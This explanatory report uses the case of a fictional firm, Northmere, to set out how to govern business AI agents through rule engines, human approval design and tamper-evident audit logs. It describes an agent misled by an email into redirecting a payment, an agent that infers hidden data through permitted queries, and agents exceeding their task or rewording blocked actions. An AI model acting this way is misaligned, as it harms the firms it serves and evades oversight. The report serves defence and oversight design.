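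The test is more useful for showing what each part of the design contributes. VeriWeave wrongly allowed 28.7% of actions without the evidence check, 21.2% without the rule that "deny" overrides other decisions, and 12.8% without the rule that sends unknown actions to review.

In a smaller test, two people independently labelled 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian rules. They agreed on every case and would have allowed 80, reviewed 20 and denied 50. VeriWeave, Open Policy Agent and Cedar each matched them in 80% of cases, while Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model, matched them in 97.3%. None of the four allowed an action that the people would have stopped.

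Each rule engine made 30 errors, all of them cases it sent to review that both people would have allowed. These errors probably come from the rules rather than the engines. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote the rules for all three systems, and their own provisional labels had also marked for review 30 cases that the two people allowed. Less cautious rules might have done much better.

Such caution could still create a lot of work, since the engines sent 37.5% of the acceptable cases to review. If Northmere's rules did the same, staff would have to check 375 of every 1,000 legitimate payments.

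Gemma's result is good evidence that a model can apply written policies sensibly to clear cases, and these cases probably were clear, since the two people agreed on all of them. The result is weaker evidence of safety. Only 70 cases called for review or denial, so even with no wrong approvals among them, the true rate of wrong approvals for similar cases could be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. Gemma was also not tested on the larger set of cases, which included forged signatures, outdated documents and other attempts to deceive the system.

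### What Aegis shows about known attacks

Aegis checks tool calls for dangerous content. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns. These cover known attacks, such as adding a command that deletes a table to a database query. Aegis then applies the company's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

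Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) tested AEGIS on 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls. It blocked every attack and wrongly flagged six harmless calls (1.2%). In a separate run of 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is small compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond.

The delay and the false alarms are easier to interpret than the perfect score. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack. How often a company sees this error would depend on how often its agents write database queries. Agents that write reports from a database might trigger it constantly.

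Aegis's developers selected the 48 attacks from published techniques. The test shows that the patterns recognize the kinds of attack they were written for. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence, and attackers have good reason to use techniques that weren't tested. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports that another system's pattern filter caught only about 13 of 50 adversarial prompts.

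Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new kinds of attack and can't stop calls that bypass its software. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which two of Aegis's developers co-wrote, presents the results as evidence that checking calls in advance is feasible, and argues that no single kind of mechanism is enough.

A check for malicious command patterns would also have missed the Northmere theft, because the agent sent only a correctly formatted account number. Northmere therefore still needs its rule about who changed the account.

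### Fixed rules compared with model-based checks

A model-based check asks a language model whether a proposed action is acceptable. It has different strengths from a fixed rule:

| | Fixed rules | Model-based checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Conditions that someone foresaw and that the available data can express | Also free text and unexpected cases |
| **Errors** | The same mistake in every matching case; often too many reviews | Mistakes in individual cases, which may differ between runs |
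| **Cost** | Milliseconds per check, but people have to write and maintain the rules | Often a second or more and a charge per check, but fewer rules to write |
| **Explanation** | The rule and the facts that triggered it, which an auditor can recompute | A plausible written reason, which may not be what produced the decision |
| **Manipulation** | Persuasive wording has no effect, but false facts and gaps in the rules do | Persuasive wording and false facts can both work |

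Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for agents in three fields and found that fixed rules written in code could enforce 74% of them. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks, such as whether the customer asking to cancel a ticket owns it. The 26% that code could not enforce included requirements about tone, invented information, the order of a conversation and common sense. One requirement was that an airline's agent not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. A check for the exact word "compensation" would miss a customer who asked for "some money back".

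A delay matters less for Northmere's invoices than it might in a customer chat. In the VeriWeave tests, Gemma averaged 1.34 seconds per case and Open Policy Agent 1.89 milliseconds, although the two ran on different systems. Checking all six steps of an invoice with such a model would add about eight seconds, and the payment waits for the treasurer's afternoon release anyway. The risk of manipulation is a better reason not to rely on a model alone.

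### How to combine the two

*AgentTrust* (2026) checks each action against 170 fixed rules first and sends only ambiguous cases to a model. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a similar design. Before the agent reads any outside content, the system makes a plan from the trusted task description and the list of tools. Code then compares every call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. Both designs save money because most calls never reach the model.

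Sending only flagged calls to the model has a drawback. If the fixed rules contain a gap, an action that slips through it never gets a second look. Northmere should therefore also use the model on actions that pass the rules but would be hard to reverse. It could combine the checks like this:

1. Fixed rules check every action. If they block one, no model can overrule them.
2. If the rules allow an action that is easy to reverse, it runs.
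3. If they allow an action that is hard to reverse, a model looks for anything unusual and can send it to a person.
4. If the rules call for a review, a model may clear the action only if it is low in value and easy to reverse.

The fourth step would reduce the needless reviews that VeriWeave's rules produced. For example, a model could clear a ticket that the rules held because a supplier wrote "thanks, all settled" instead of using the expected form, but it could not clear a new bank account.

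The model should receive facts from Northmere's systems wherever possible, not just the email that may have misled the agent. Those facts might be that the supplier has used the same bank for nine years and that the new account is in another country. If the model also has to read the email, its answer is no more trustworthy than any other model output based on untrusted text.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest treating a model's check as one more step in the path. The engine stores the model's answer, and a fixed rule decides what to do with it. An auditor can then confirm that the engine applied the rule correctly to the stored answer, even though they can't make the model repeat it.

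Combined checks still make mistakes. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with past runs, applies a fixed rule to sensitive values and asks a model about ambiguous cases. It stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections in two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs continue. At those rates, Northmere would interrupt about 49 harmless invoices a day, and an attacker who kept trying could expect roughly one in 18 otherwise successful attempts to get through.

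The check also has to come before the action. Millstone and colleagues tested a model that reviewed only the agent's messages, after the tools had run. Protected data still leaked or a forbidden change went through in 58.6% of runs, compared with none when their system checked the tool calls themselves. The comparison provides little evidence about how well models work as reviewers, because this model never had a chance to stop a tool call.

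### When every rule allows the wrong action

Suppose half of a delivery to Northmere is faulty. The buyer sends that half back and agrees a credit with the supplier by phone, but forgets to record the return. The invoice then arrives for the full amount. It matches the order and the recorded delivery, and the payment would go to the account that procurement confirmed years ago, so every rule allows it and Northmere pays for goods it returned.

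The engine applied its rules correctly, but a fixed rule can only compare a proposed action with recorded facts. Adding a rule about returned goods wouldn't help until someone recorded the return. A model might detect the problem if the buyer had mentioned the return in an email, but not if the only evidence was a phone call.

The rules may also allow several actions when only one is right. In a dispute, the agent might have permission to request a delivery note, ask the buyer or close the ticket. If it closes the ticket while the supplier is still waiting for an answer, it is still acting within its permissions. Northmere could require a reply from the buyer before the ticket closes, but code can't easily determine whether that reply settles the dispute.

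A series of permitted actions can also produce a forbidden result. In one of Millstone and colleagues' tests, the system hid customers' email addresses from the agent but still let it filter records by them. The agent tried different names and counted the matches, which revealed parts of the hidden addresses. The system allowed each query, and the exact-match test for leaks recorded no failure. Limiting the number of such queries might have helped, but someone would first have had to foresee this method.

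A policy engine checks only the actions an agent proposes, so if the agent overlooks an invoice, no tool call reaches the engine. Northmere can catch this with a daily search for invoices that have no payment proposal, recorded hold or open question. The search should run on its own schedule and compare the finance system with the mailbox, because an overlooked invoice won't appear in the agent's list of completed work.

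## Deciding when a person must approve

Unlike a fixed rule, a person can judge a case that nobody foresaw, sometimes using facts that exist only in someone's memory. For example, the Northmere buyer who sent back half of a faulty delivery could have stopped the company from paying for all of it if someone had asked.

But the €18,400 theft also had a human approver, the treasurer. Approval helps only if the right cases reach a person who has the time and evidence to judge them.

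### Whether approval can replace other controls

Kaptein and colleagues accept that a person who sees an agent's whole path can exercise judgement that no policy can replicate, but they object to treating approval as a complete safeguard. Many agents will produce more requests than people can read, and a reviewer who gets a long, dense request under time pressure may simply approve it. The agent may also have done harm before it asks, for example by sending confidential prices to an outside service while preparing a letter for approval. An attacker can also lead the agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless.

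They conclude that human approval is one step in governance and can't replace the rest of it. Something else has to determine when to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what the approval permits. At Northmere, the policy engine does this.

But whoever writes the engine's rules has to foresee which cases will need a person. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list all the ways a flexible agent might fail, so people have to assess its actions as it works. The returned delivery supports their argument, because its invoice matched every record and a rule that escalates mismatches would not have sent it to a reviewer.

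Rule-based triggers do have the limit this reply describes, but that doesn't justify asking a person about everything. Mitchell and colleagues themselves argue that constant oversight wears down the attention and skill it depends on. Northmere can address both problems by sending people a small random sample of invoices as well as those its rules select. It should also let any employee put a payment on hold, so that the buyer doesn't have to wait to be asked.

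### The workload for 1,000 invoices

If a clerk needs three minutes per invoice, reviewing all 1,000 takes 50 hours a day, the work of more than six full-time clerks. Reviewing 100 takes five hours.

Suppose the agent produces 59 faulty invoices a day, as it would if the model handled all six steps, and the engine's rules select 100 invoices for review, including 40 of the faulty ones. If reviewers catch 80% of those, they stop 32. The other 27 pass, eight because a reviewer missed the error and 19 because nobody reviewed them. The choice of invoices matters a great deal, because a random 100 would include only about six faulty ones.

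At the same catch rate, reviewing all 1,000 invoices would stop 47 faulty ones, 15 more than selective review, but would take an extra 45 hours. Reviewers with ten times as many invoices to check would probably become less careful. If their catch rate fell below 54%, they would stop fewer faulty invoices than the 32 that selective review stops.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by coding agents. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then steadily worsened. When the system escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated only 64% of actions. No people took part, and the result follows from the assumed fatigue, so Northmere can't use it to decide where to set its own limit.

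### How well people review an agent's work

The 80% catch rate is also an assumption, and it may be optimistic because reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

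In *Bias in the Loop*, a randomised experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to spot.

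Northmere's code can already catch many of the easy errors by comparing figures, so the errors left for people are more like the third kind, such as a surcharge that the contract doesn't allow. At a 31% catch rate, reviewers would stop about 12 of the 40 faulty invoices instead of 32. Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help much, since a bonus for the best 10% of participants had no consistent effect.

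Accounts clerks may be more careful than online workers, who have no stake in the figures. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six.

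Some of the best data on permission requests comes from coding agents. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before it runs a command. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were willing to refuse when asked about a whole piece of work.

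An experiment in the later post is more worrying. In each of 1,053 sessions with paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these figures to promote that check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. That could explain a low catch rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the rate fell as sessions went on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

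The EU's AI Act says people who oversee high-risk systems should remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Awareness is unlikely to be enough if reviewers have hundreds of requests to get through. Kaptein and colleagues warn that sending every action to a reviewer would technically comply with the Act's oversight rule but defeat its purpose.

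### What should trigger a review

A review is worth its cost if

$$p \times c \times L > r$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $c$ is the chance that the reviewer notices, $L$ is the loss the company couldn't recover and $r$ is the cost of the review. At €40 an hour, three minutes of a clerk's time cost €2. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors, Northmere should review payments above €2,500. For a new supplier with an error rate of 1%, the threshold falls to €250. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, the thresholds are about six times as high, and Northmere would do better to improve the reviews first.

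The formula treats each review separately, so it leaves out how one more request affects a tired reviewer. It also shouldn't be reduced to a limit on the invoice amount. A fraudster who learns that nobody reviews payments under €2,500 can send ten invoices for €2,400 each, so the engine should also add up recent payments to each supplier.

Some actions should be blocked outright rather than sent to a person for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven that went too far. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since 88% of participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport but only 21% allowed a public post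 about the trip.

Another group first wrote standing rules that set each type of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive actions that came back to them. The two groups' percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only actions that an "ask" rule returned. But Yan is right that an "ask" rule postpones a decision and offers no protection if people usually say yes. Northmere already knows that its agent should never enter a bank account from an email, so the engine should block that action without asking a clerk.

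Repeated approvals can also help improve the rules. If reviewers approve the same carrier's fuel surcharge every week, the engine could propose a rule that allows it up to a fixed amount. A person should confirm the rule, because the reviewers may have been approving the surcharge out of habit.

### What the reviewer should see

An approval request can leave out the information that would make a person refuse it. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some supplier invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor, which looks fine because the user wanted to send the auditor a report.

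The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
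| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence had an uncertain benefit. After adjustment, it led to about 8 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the 95% interval ran from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers made seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each of the fuller screens.

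Hossain and colleagues recommend quoting the original restriction, showing the exact action, stating its combined effect, and linking each claim to its evidence. Northmere's treasurer saw only the supplier's name and the amount, €18,400. A better screen would have shown that the payment was going to an account the invoice agent had entered that morning from an email, and that procurement had not confirmed the account. Below that, it would have linked to the email and the supplier record.

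These facts should come from the business systems, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who believed an agent's log that recorded three items in an online shopping cart when the cart held two.

Their work also gives a reason not to judge a screen by how easy it is to use. In the last of three studies, each with 12 people, a new display helped participants find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

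Small details of the approval screen can discourage people from objecting. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. Their overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. For Northmere, though, wrongly rejecting an invoice usually causes a delay, while wrongly approving one can lose the company the payment. Rejecting should therefore take one click, and someone else can work out the correct amount later.

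For difficult disputes, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This takes longer, but it stops the recommendation from influencing their first judgement.

### Second reviewers and the limits of one approval

If two reviewers work independently and each catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. But if each catches only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, together they catch about 25%, so two careless reviewers are still a weak control. They may also make the same mistake if they read the same misleading screen.

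A second reviewer therefore adds most when they use different evidence from the first. For a supplier's new bank account, one procurement employee could call the supplier on the old number while another checks the account holder's name with the bank. Northmere should reserve two-person review for actions where a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse. Neither reviewer should benefit from approving the action, which rules out a clerk whose bonus depends on clearing invoices quickly.

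An approval should also cover only what the reviewer saw. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample policies blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless its path contains a human approval. As written, that policy would let one approved email cover every later email in the same task. Northmere should tie each approval to one invoice, supplier, account and amount, cancel it if any of these changes, and let it expire at the end of the day.

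Automated reviewers can also treat an action as approved when it wasn't. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

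Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the agent's output to measure how many errors reviewers miss, which can't be inferred from the share of requests they approve. Northmere could add one altered invoice a day to the review queue, with either a wrong total or a price above the contract's limit. Code must block payment of these invoices even if a reviewer approves them.

A reviewer who caught 16 of 20 test errors over 20 working days would have a measured catch rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. A month of tests can therefore identify someone who misses almost everything, but it can't rank two good reviewers. Northmere should report results for each kind of error, since an average could hide a poor result on contract rules. It should also count how many correct invoices each person rejects, because otherwise a reviewer could pass the test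 by rejecting everything.

Another warning sign is review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that are no longer for complex cases than for simple ones. Either pattern may mean that people have stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a change of task or more training. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

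### Approval beforehand or sampling afterwards

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three kinds of oversight: approving each decision, watching for exceptions, and reviewing overall results. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from the first to the second. According to an Anthropic study reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, that share exceeds 40%, and users interrupt the agent in about 9% of steps, up from about 5%. This can work for a developer who is watching the agent, but nobody at Northmere watches while an agent processes 1,000 invoices.

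Prior approval suits actions that are hard to reverse, but when actions are frequent and easy to correct, a person can review a sample of them afterwards. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, edits files within a project without a prior check, because developers can review those edits later.

If the agent wrongly closes 2% of Northmere's tickets, a daily random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of those tickets, rising to 99% over a five-day week. Sampling would soon reveal the problem, but most of the affected suppliers would still be waiting for an answer. Where an outside firm runs the agent and provides only logs, later review may be the only option, and Northmere should limit that agent to reversible actions.

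A delay can combine some advantages of both. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Northmere's payments already wait for the afternoon release, so clerks can check a sample while there is still time to stop an error.

| Action at Northmere | Review |
|---|---|
| Enter a new bank account | Two people in procurement approve it beforehand, using different evidence |
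| Pay an invoice above the threshold or with an unusual feature | One clerk approves it before the treasurer releases the payment |
| Pay a routine invoice | Clerks check a random sample before the afternoon release |
| Send contract terms outside the company | The legal team approves the exact text and recipient beforehand |
| Close a ticket | The service desk checks a random sample afterwards |

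If nobody answers a request in time, the engine should keep the action on hold and pass the request to a named deputy. If requests were approved automatically after an hour, the agent could act without review when staff are busiest.

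## Keeping logs that show what happened across systems

When the real supplier asks for its €18,400, Northmere has to find out why the money went to someone else. Suppose an investigator starts with the logs of the email, finance and ticketing systems:

| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 09:12:31 | `invoice-agent` opened message 88213 |
| Finance | 09:13:02 | `invoice-agent` matched an invoice to order 4587 |
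| Finance | 09:13:40 | `invoice-agent` proposed a payment of €18,400 |
| Finance | 15:30:12 | The treasurer released the payment |
| Ticketing | 09:13:58 | `invoice-agent` closed ticket 60312 |

Every entry is correct, but none shows the new bank account, because the agent changed it in the supplier system. The investigator also can't tell which email led to the payment, what the agent read in it, whether anyone approved the change or which version of the model was running.

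Matching log entries by time is unreliable. If 1,000 invoices arrive evenly over ten hours, a new one comes in every 36 seconds. The invoice in this example took the agent 87 seconds, so the agent is usually working on two or three at once, and each leaves similar entries. If the clocks of two systems differ by half a minute, the investigator may connect the payment to the wrong email.

### Joining the logs with a task identifier

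Northmere can avoid this guesswork by giving each incoming email a task identifier and attaching it to every action that follows. With an identifier such as `inv-118204`, a single search would have returned the whole case:

| Time | System | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12:31 | Email | `invoice-agent` | Opened message 88213 |
| 09:12:47 | Contract archive | `invoice-agent` | Read the supplier's contract |
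| 09:13:02 | Finance | `invoice-agent` | Matched the invoice to order 4587 |
| 09:13:21 | Supplier | `invoice-agent` | Changed the bank account from …4471 to …9026; source: message 88213; approval: none |
| 09:13:40 | Finance | `invoice-agent` | Proposed a payment of €18,400 to …9026 |
| 09:13:58 | Ticketing | `invoice-agent` | Closed ticket 60312 |
| 15:30:12 | Finance | Treasurer | Released the payment |

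The fourth line explains the loss and records where the agent got the account number. From the order of events alone, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the number came from the contract the agent had just read.

Fixed code should create the identifier, because a model could miscopy it or take one from an email. The finance system has to store the identifier with the payment proposal, or the record will end before the treasurer releases the payment six hours later. If an older system has no field for the identifier, the policy engine can store that system's own transaction number alongside the identifier.

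The engine should write the joined record because it receives every proposed action, whereas the agent might leave something out. Northmere can compare the record with each system's log every night. If the finance log contains a payment proposal from the agent that the joined record lacks, the proposal bypassed the engine.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends starting the record before the agent's first action, with its objective, permissions, configuration and rules, and then logging changes of state, actions, escalations and human decisions. For Northmere, each entry also needs the values before and after a change, the result the tool returned, the version of the rule that allowed the action, and any person the agent acted for.

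### What OpenTelemetry has standardised so far

If Northmere invented its own names for these fields, other tools wouldn't recognise them. The developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, had this problem with the home-made tags that linked their agents' calls. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes a new tag that no existing tool could read, and proposes using OpenTelemetry's names instead.

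OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines a common format for monitoring data. In this format, a span is the record of one operation, such as a model call, and a trace is a linked set of spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for an agent's name, identifier and version. It also provides a field for the conversation a step belongs to, where Northmere could put its task identifier. Separate fields record the model the company requested and the model that answered, which can help reveal a silent update.

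OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI aren't final. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026), which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, 2026). On 4 December, everything in it still had the status "Development" (Holloran, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, 2026). One field that Holloran calls `cache_write` was `cache_creation` in an earlier version. A report that uses an old name may show zero, so Northmere should stay on one version until it has tested the next.

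More products now generate these traces. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public trial of trace export in October. But adding support for each new agent framework still takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry is testing whether AI agents can do much of that work.

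The conventions mainly help developers find faults and leave out information an auditor needs. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* found no field to record whether a policy permitted a tool call, whether a person approved it or who had delegated the authority. Northmere would have to add these fields itself.

Some common monitoring practices also don't suit an audit. Monitoring tools often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough to measure speed but could leave out a payment the auditor needs to see. Holloran explains that the span for a model call should include any automatic retries so that it shows the full waiting time, but Northmere needs a separate entry for every payment attempt.

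### Five conditions for a reliable audit

Nian and colleagues set out five properties an agent's record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible conclusion. They write that conclusion as

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action, $c$ its context, $\nu$ whether it complied with a policy, $r$ who was responsible and $\sigma$ the protection of the record. Each part depends on one property:

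| Property | Auditor's question | How Northmere's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that the agent edited a supplier, but not the old and new account numbers |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It leaves out the blocked attempts before a successful one |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no field for procurement's approval |
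| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the translation agent, but not the agent or clerk that called it |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit it without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure both the share of actions in the record and the share of necessary fields in each entry, because counting entries alone can make a poor log look good. The three logs at the start cover five of the seven actions in the case, or 71%. A log could cover all seven and still be nearly useless if it recorded only each action's name and time. If an auditor needs five fields to reconstruct an action, each entry would have only two of them, or 40%.

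Context matters because the same final action can be innocent or suspicious. In one example, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text, gets a person's approval and sends the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or looked for a way around them.

A step missing from the log is also ambiguous, because it may never have happened or the software may have failed to record it. The engine can reduce this doubt by logging the start and end of each stage, including stages in which nothing happened.

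Nian and colleagues claim that an agent system can't be accountable unless it is auditable. This follows largely from their definition of accountability, which includes being able to determine whether the system complied. If the logs are missing, Northmere can still hold someone responsible for the loss, but it can't show that the person or the agent broke a rule.

They argue that any sixth property would either fall under one of the five or limit how a company collects evidence, as privacy does. They don't prove this formally and haven't tested all five on a single working system. The list is useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't give Northmere a tested threshold for a sufficient log.

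### How one missing field can make a rule undecidable

Northmere requires procurement to approve every change to a supplier's bank account. Whether an auditor can check this rule depends on what the log says about approval:

| Approval field | Did the change comply? |
|---|---|
| "Procurement, 10:42, account …9026" | Yes |
| "None" | No |
| The log has no such field | Undecidable |

In the last case, procurement may have called the supplier and approved the change without any system recording it, so the auditor can't assume from the missing record that nobody approved the change.

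Nian and colleagues state this as a general result. If $F_\pi$ is the set of fields needed to check rule $\pi$, and $\hat F$ is the set available in all the relevant log entries, then

$$F_\pi \not\subseteq \hat F \;\Rightarrow\; \pi = \bot$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that the record doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the action complied. Logging more events without the approval field doesn't help. If three of Northmere's 20 rules depend on approvals, a log without that field can be used to check compliance with at most 17 of the 20, or 85%.

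The paper says this isn't a deep result, and the result relies on every listed field being necessary. In practice, an auditor may need fewer fields to prove a violation than to prove compliance. If Northmere also forbids the agent to change bank accounts at all, the name `invoice-agent` in the entry proves a violation whether or not anyone approved the change.

Before the agent goes live, Northmere should list the fields each rule needs and check whether a real log contains them. It could also make one approved and one unapproved change to a dummy supplier, then ask a colleague to identify the approved change from the log.

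This only works for rules that code can check. Nian and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. The log can store the agent's message, but someone still has to judge what a reader could infer from it.

### How a hash chain reveals tampering

The employee who set up the agent may be tempted to alter the log after an expensive mistake. Nian and colleagues rank protection against this on four levels:

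| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Editable | None | Anyone with write access can change the past unnoticed |
| 1. Append-only | The system refuses to delete or reorder entries | Nothing in the entries themselves would reveal a change |
| 2. Hash-chained | Each entry contains a code calculated from the one before | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
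| 3. Signed | A secret key signs entries or batches of entries | Someone who obtains the key can sign false entries |

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. Changing even one character gives a different code, and finding another text with the same code is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the code for entry $i$ depends on its content $e_i$ and on the previous code:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

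Part of the record of the theft might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Matched the invoice to order 4587 | 5c1e | 82d0 |
| 4 | Changed the account to …9026 | 82d0 | b7f4 |
| 5 | Proposed €18,400 to …9026 | b7f4 | 19ac |

If someone edits entry 4 to hide the new account, the entry's hash changes from b7f4 to, say, 03e9, but entry 5 still contains b7f4. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

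An administrator could avoid this by recalculating every later hash as well. A signature prevents that if the secret key is in a separate service the administrator can't use. Deleting the newest entries is harder to detect, because the shorter chain is still consistent. Northmere should therefore send the latest hash and the number of entries to internal audit every evening.

Signing and chaining log entries is practical, since Aegis already does both for its records of tool calls. But Northmere has to set this up in advance, because signing an old log proves only that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Signing also doesn't correct false entries, so if a fault in the engine writes "approved" for an unapproved change, the chain will preserve the error.

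### How much is known about existing agents

Nian and colleagues argue that many agents lack the basis for a proper audit, citing a scan of six well-known open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their scanner, Agent Audit, examined the code without running it and reported 617 security findings, of which it rated 269 critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

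These figures are only a proxy for auditability, because the scan looked for security flaws, not missing log fields. A flaw can undermine a log, for example when an agent without proper authentication acts under another's name. But a project may keep complete records or no useful ones, however many flaws it has.

The count is also uncertain, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the tool, the tool classified 615 of its 680 raw findings as likely false alarms. All the projects were open-source, so the scan provides no direct evidence about the commercial products a company like Northmere might buy.

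The researchers also tested whether an auditor could work out which agent wrote each part of a text after the logs were gone. Their method slightly adjusts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the correct agent.

When the researchers removed all agent identities, correct attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods scored at most 4.2%, so some information remained, but not enough to blame a particular agent. Picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' low scores suggest that the test was stricter than just choosing an agent.

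Even a much better version would have helped little with the theft, because the pattern requires a passage of text and the agent's decisive action was to enter an account number. The method also can't show whether that action complied with a rule, or repair a log that someone has altered.

### What Northmere can replay

An auditor can recalculate a fixed rule's decision if Northmere stores the version of the rule and the inputs as they stood at the time. After the theft, procurement restored the supplier's real account. A lookup now would show procurement as the last to change the account, and the rule that should have blocked the payment would allow it. The log has to show that `invoice-agent` was the last to change the account as of the morning of the theft.

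A model can give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero. Northmere therefore has to store the model's actual output and the complete text the model received. OpenTelemetry records neither by default, so someone has to turn this recording on.

Northmere can use the saved outputs to replay a case in a test copy of its systems. Wherever the original run called the model or a tool, the replay uses the stored output instead. This shows whether the surrounding code behaved correctly. The replay must have no access to the live finance system, or it could pay the invoice again.

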